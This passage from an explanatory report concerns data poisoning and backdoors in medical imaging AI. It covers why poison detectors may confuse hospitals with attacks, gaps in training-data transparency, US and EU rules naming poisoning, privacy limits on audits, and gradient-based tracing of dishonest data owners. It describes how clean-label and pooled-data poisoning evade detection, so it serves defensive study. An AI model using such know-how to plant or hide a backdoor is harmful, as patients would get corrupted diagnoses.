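They also found that networks trained only to diagnose disease often separated images by hospital perfectly, even for hospitals they hadn't seen in training. Zech and colleagues' study had left open whether such networks could do this. This makes it more likely that a poison detector would pick out a hospital instead of an attack.

An auditor can't tell from disease rates which hospital has false labels. If an attacker removed half of CheXpert's pneumothorax labels, the recorded rate would fall to about 4.6%, almost the same as the 4.66% in the NIH collection. To detect this, experts would have to re-read some of the films not labelled as pneumothorax.

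Attempts to protect unusual patients can have the same problem. Group robustness methods train a model to perform well on every group of patients, including small ones, but *Like Oil and Water* (2025) reports that these methods have difficulty distinguishing legitimate examples from poison. Removing unusual examples may harm the children in hospital E, while giving those examples more weight may strengthen an attack.

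### Datasets with no known origin

In December 2025, The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reported that Springer Nature was retracting or removing nearly 40 publications about neural networks trained on one dataset of children's faces. The dataset had about 2,900 photographs, roughly half of them labelled as showing autistic children. Its creator had downloaded images from websites about autism and shared them on Kaggle. The publisher was concerned about consent and whether the data was reliable.

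These were ordinary photographs, not clinical images, and the report describes no poisoning, but the case shows how much research can depend on labels that nobody can trace to a diagnosis. A hash could have shown that every team used the same files, but neither a hash nor a poison detector could have shown that a child had autism.

Commercial developers also often publish little about their data. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined the public summaries of 691 devices cleared in the US up to 2023 and found that 53% left out the size of the training set. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) covered 1,012 devices and found that more than 90% of the summaries didn't give the source of the training data.

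In Europe, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) assessed the public documents for 14 certified radiology products in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*. They scored each product on how much of the information they sought was available. The median score was 29%, and training data was one of the main gaps.

These surveys show that a hospital buying a device usually can't check from public documents whether the device's training set included a collection with known faults. The figures can't be used to count the developers who lack records, because a manufacturer may have given the regulator details that never appeared in the public summary.

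### What the rules require

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI-enabled medical devices before sale. In its draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the agency asks manufacturers to describe where their data came from, how they established the reference standard, and how they kept training and test data separate. It also lists data poisoning among the security threats to consider. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, isn't binding, and a manufacturer may meet the law another way, but ignoring the guidance risks questions and delay.

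Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, maintain processes to keep the device secure, and give the FDA a list of its software components. That list would include the software library used to build a neural network, but it doesn't have to include the network's training images.

The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, which include most AI medical devices that need outside certification. Article 10 requires developers to manage the quality of their data, which includes considering where it came from and how they collected, labelled and cleaned it. The data must be representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Article 15 requires suitable cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

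The Act explicitly refers to poisoning, so a developer will have to address the threat. It doesn't prescribe a particular test, such as spectral signatures, so the developer can choose how. Abtahi and colleagues write that the Act has no specific requirements for adversarial testing, but their description leaves out the reference to poisoning.

These duties are binding law, but they don't yet apply to medical devices. The EU postponed them through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives two new dates for high-risk systems, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. Until then, developers must follow the existing Medical Device Regulation, which requires sound software development and information security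 but has no specific rules on training data.

In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published non-binding guidance called *AI Data Security*. It recommends tracking where data came from, checking hashes when storing or moving it, and using digital signatures to authenticate changes. It covers AI in general, so it doesn't explain how to keep a signature valid when a hospital de-identifies a DICOM file.

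The Health Sector Coordinating Council's Cybersecurity Working Group, a coalition of more than 400 US healthcare organisations, published voluntary guidance for hospitals and manufacturers in November 2025. According to Tamang, it treats model poisoning and data corruption as threats that need their own incident response plans, and calls for AI medical devices that are secure by design.

Tamang also describes Executive Order 14409, which President Trump's administration issued on 2 June 2026. It directs federal agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, get cybersecurity tools. The order doesn't mention data poisoning or give hospitals any instructions.

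### Does privacy law prevent audits?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes some attacks harder to detect, which attackers can exploit. To find a coordinated attack, an auditor may need to compare many patients' records, sometimes across hospitals. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both restrict such analysis. They say most institutions avoid large-scale searches for anomalies in identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

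The researchers acknowledge that both laws allow some processing for healthcare operations and security, and conclude that hospitals face operational hurdles, not "insurmountable legal barriers". They project that privacy protections could delay detection by 12 to 24 months in the European Health Data Space, a planned system for sharing health data across the EU, but nobody has measured such a delay.

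Privacy law also supports some of the checks an auditor needs. HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, and to protect that data from improper alteration. HIPAA lets a hospital keep a code that links de-identified records to the originals, as long as the code isn't derived from patient information and the hospital doesn't reveal how the code works.

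Many checks don't require patient data to leave the hospital. An auditor can send the hospital a suspicious film from a public dataset. Staff can find the original through the stored code, repeat the de-identification and conversion, and report whether the result matches the public file, without the auditor seeing the patient's name. This works only if the hospital has kept the code and the original, and is willing to spend staff time on someone else's dataset.

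Testing each hospital separately can also make poison easier to find. Abtahi and colleagues imagine 50 institutions that each contribute 20,000 samples, with 250 poisoned samples coming from one of them. They call this poison invisible to statistical detection because it makes up only 0.025% of the pooled data. But it makes up 1.25% of that institution's data, a share 50 times as large. Under the lemma for spectral signatures, the poison would then need to lie only about a seventh as far from the clean data, if the clean data varied equally in both cases. A hospital could run this test on its own images, but it could also lie about the result.

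### Finding the source when nobody can see the data

In federated learning, the server has no images to search, so defences examine what each participant sends during training. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, found that these defences often work poorly when data differs greatly between participants, as it does between hospitals. Their alternative, FLForensics, is used after someone notices a wrong prediction on a suspicious input, and traces the error to the participants that caused it. They tested it on five benchmark datasets.

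In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method for a stricter setting, in which cryptography hides the training data from everyone involved in training. The method compares examples' gradients, which give the direction in which training on each example would push the network's weights. If a training film and a misdiagnosed film have similar gradients, training on the first makes that misdiagnosis more likely.

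1. During training, save compressed gradients for every example at several points.
2. When someone reports a wrong prediction, calculate the gradient that would make that prediction more likely.
3. Measure how closely each saved gradient matches it.
4. Average the highest scores for each data owner, usually the top 32, and rank the owners.

The fourth step matters because most of a dishonest hospital's films may be clean. Suppose 32 of its 5,000 films score 0.8 and the rest average zero. The average over all of them would be about 0.005, but the average of the top 32 would be 0.8. The method reveals one score per owner, not one per film, because scores for single films could show whether a particular patient's image was in the training set.

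Rose and colleagues tested ten data owners with CIFAR-10. They set the threshold for accusing an owner so that ordinary errors would lead to false accusations 0.1% of the time. The table shows the share of dishonest owners the method identified.

| Attack | One dishonest owner | Four dishonest owners |
|---|---:|---:|
| Visible trigger with false labels | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| False labels in one subgroup | 72.2% | 24.0% |
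| Clean-label, aimed at chosen images | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean-label, with a trigger | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The method is much weaker against clean-label attacks, especially when several owners contribute poisoned images. The ranking can still help when the threshold fails. In the third row, a dishonest owner always ranked first, so an investigator would have known whom to investigate first, even without enough evidence for an accusation.

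This method partly counters the claim that federated learning hides the source of an attack. It needs gradients saved during training, so nobody can add it after an attack. Someone also has to notice a wrong prediction, and a backdoor may not cause any until the attacker uses it.

Rose and colleagues also gave all ten owners nearly the same mix of classes, and none of their data was medical. Hospitals differ much more. If only hospital E treats children, the films most similar to a misdiagnosed child's film will probably come from E, and the method could rank E first for an ordinary mistake. Rose and colleagues note that a false accusation could have legal consequences for the data owner. A hospital at the top of the ranking should therefore get a chance to check its original films and records before anyone removes its data or accuses it of an attack.
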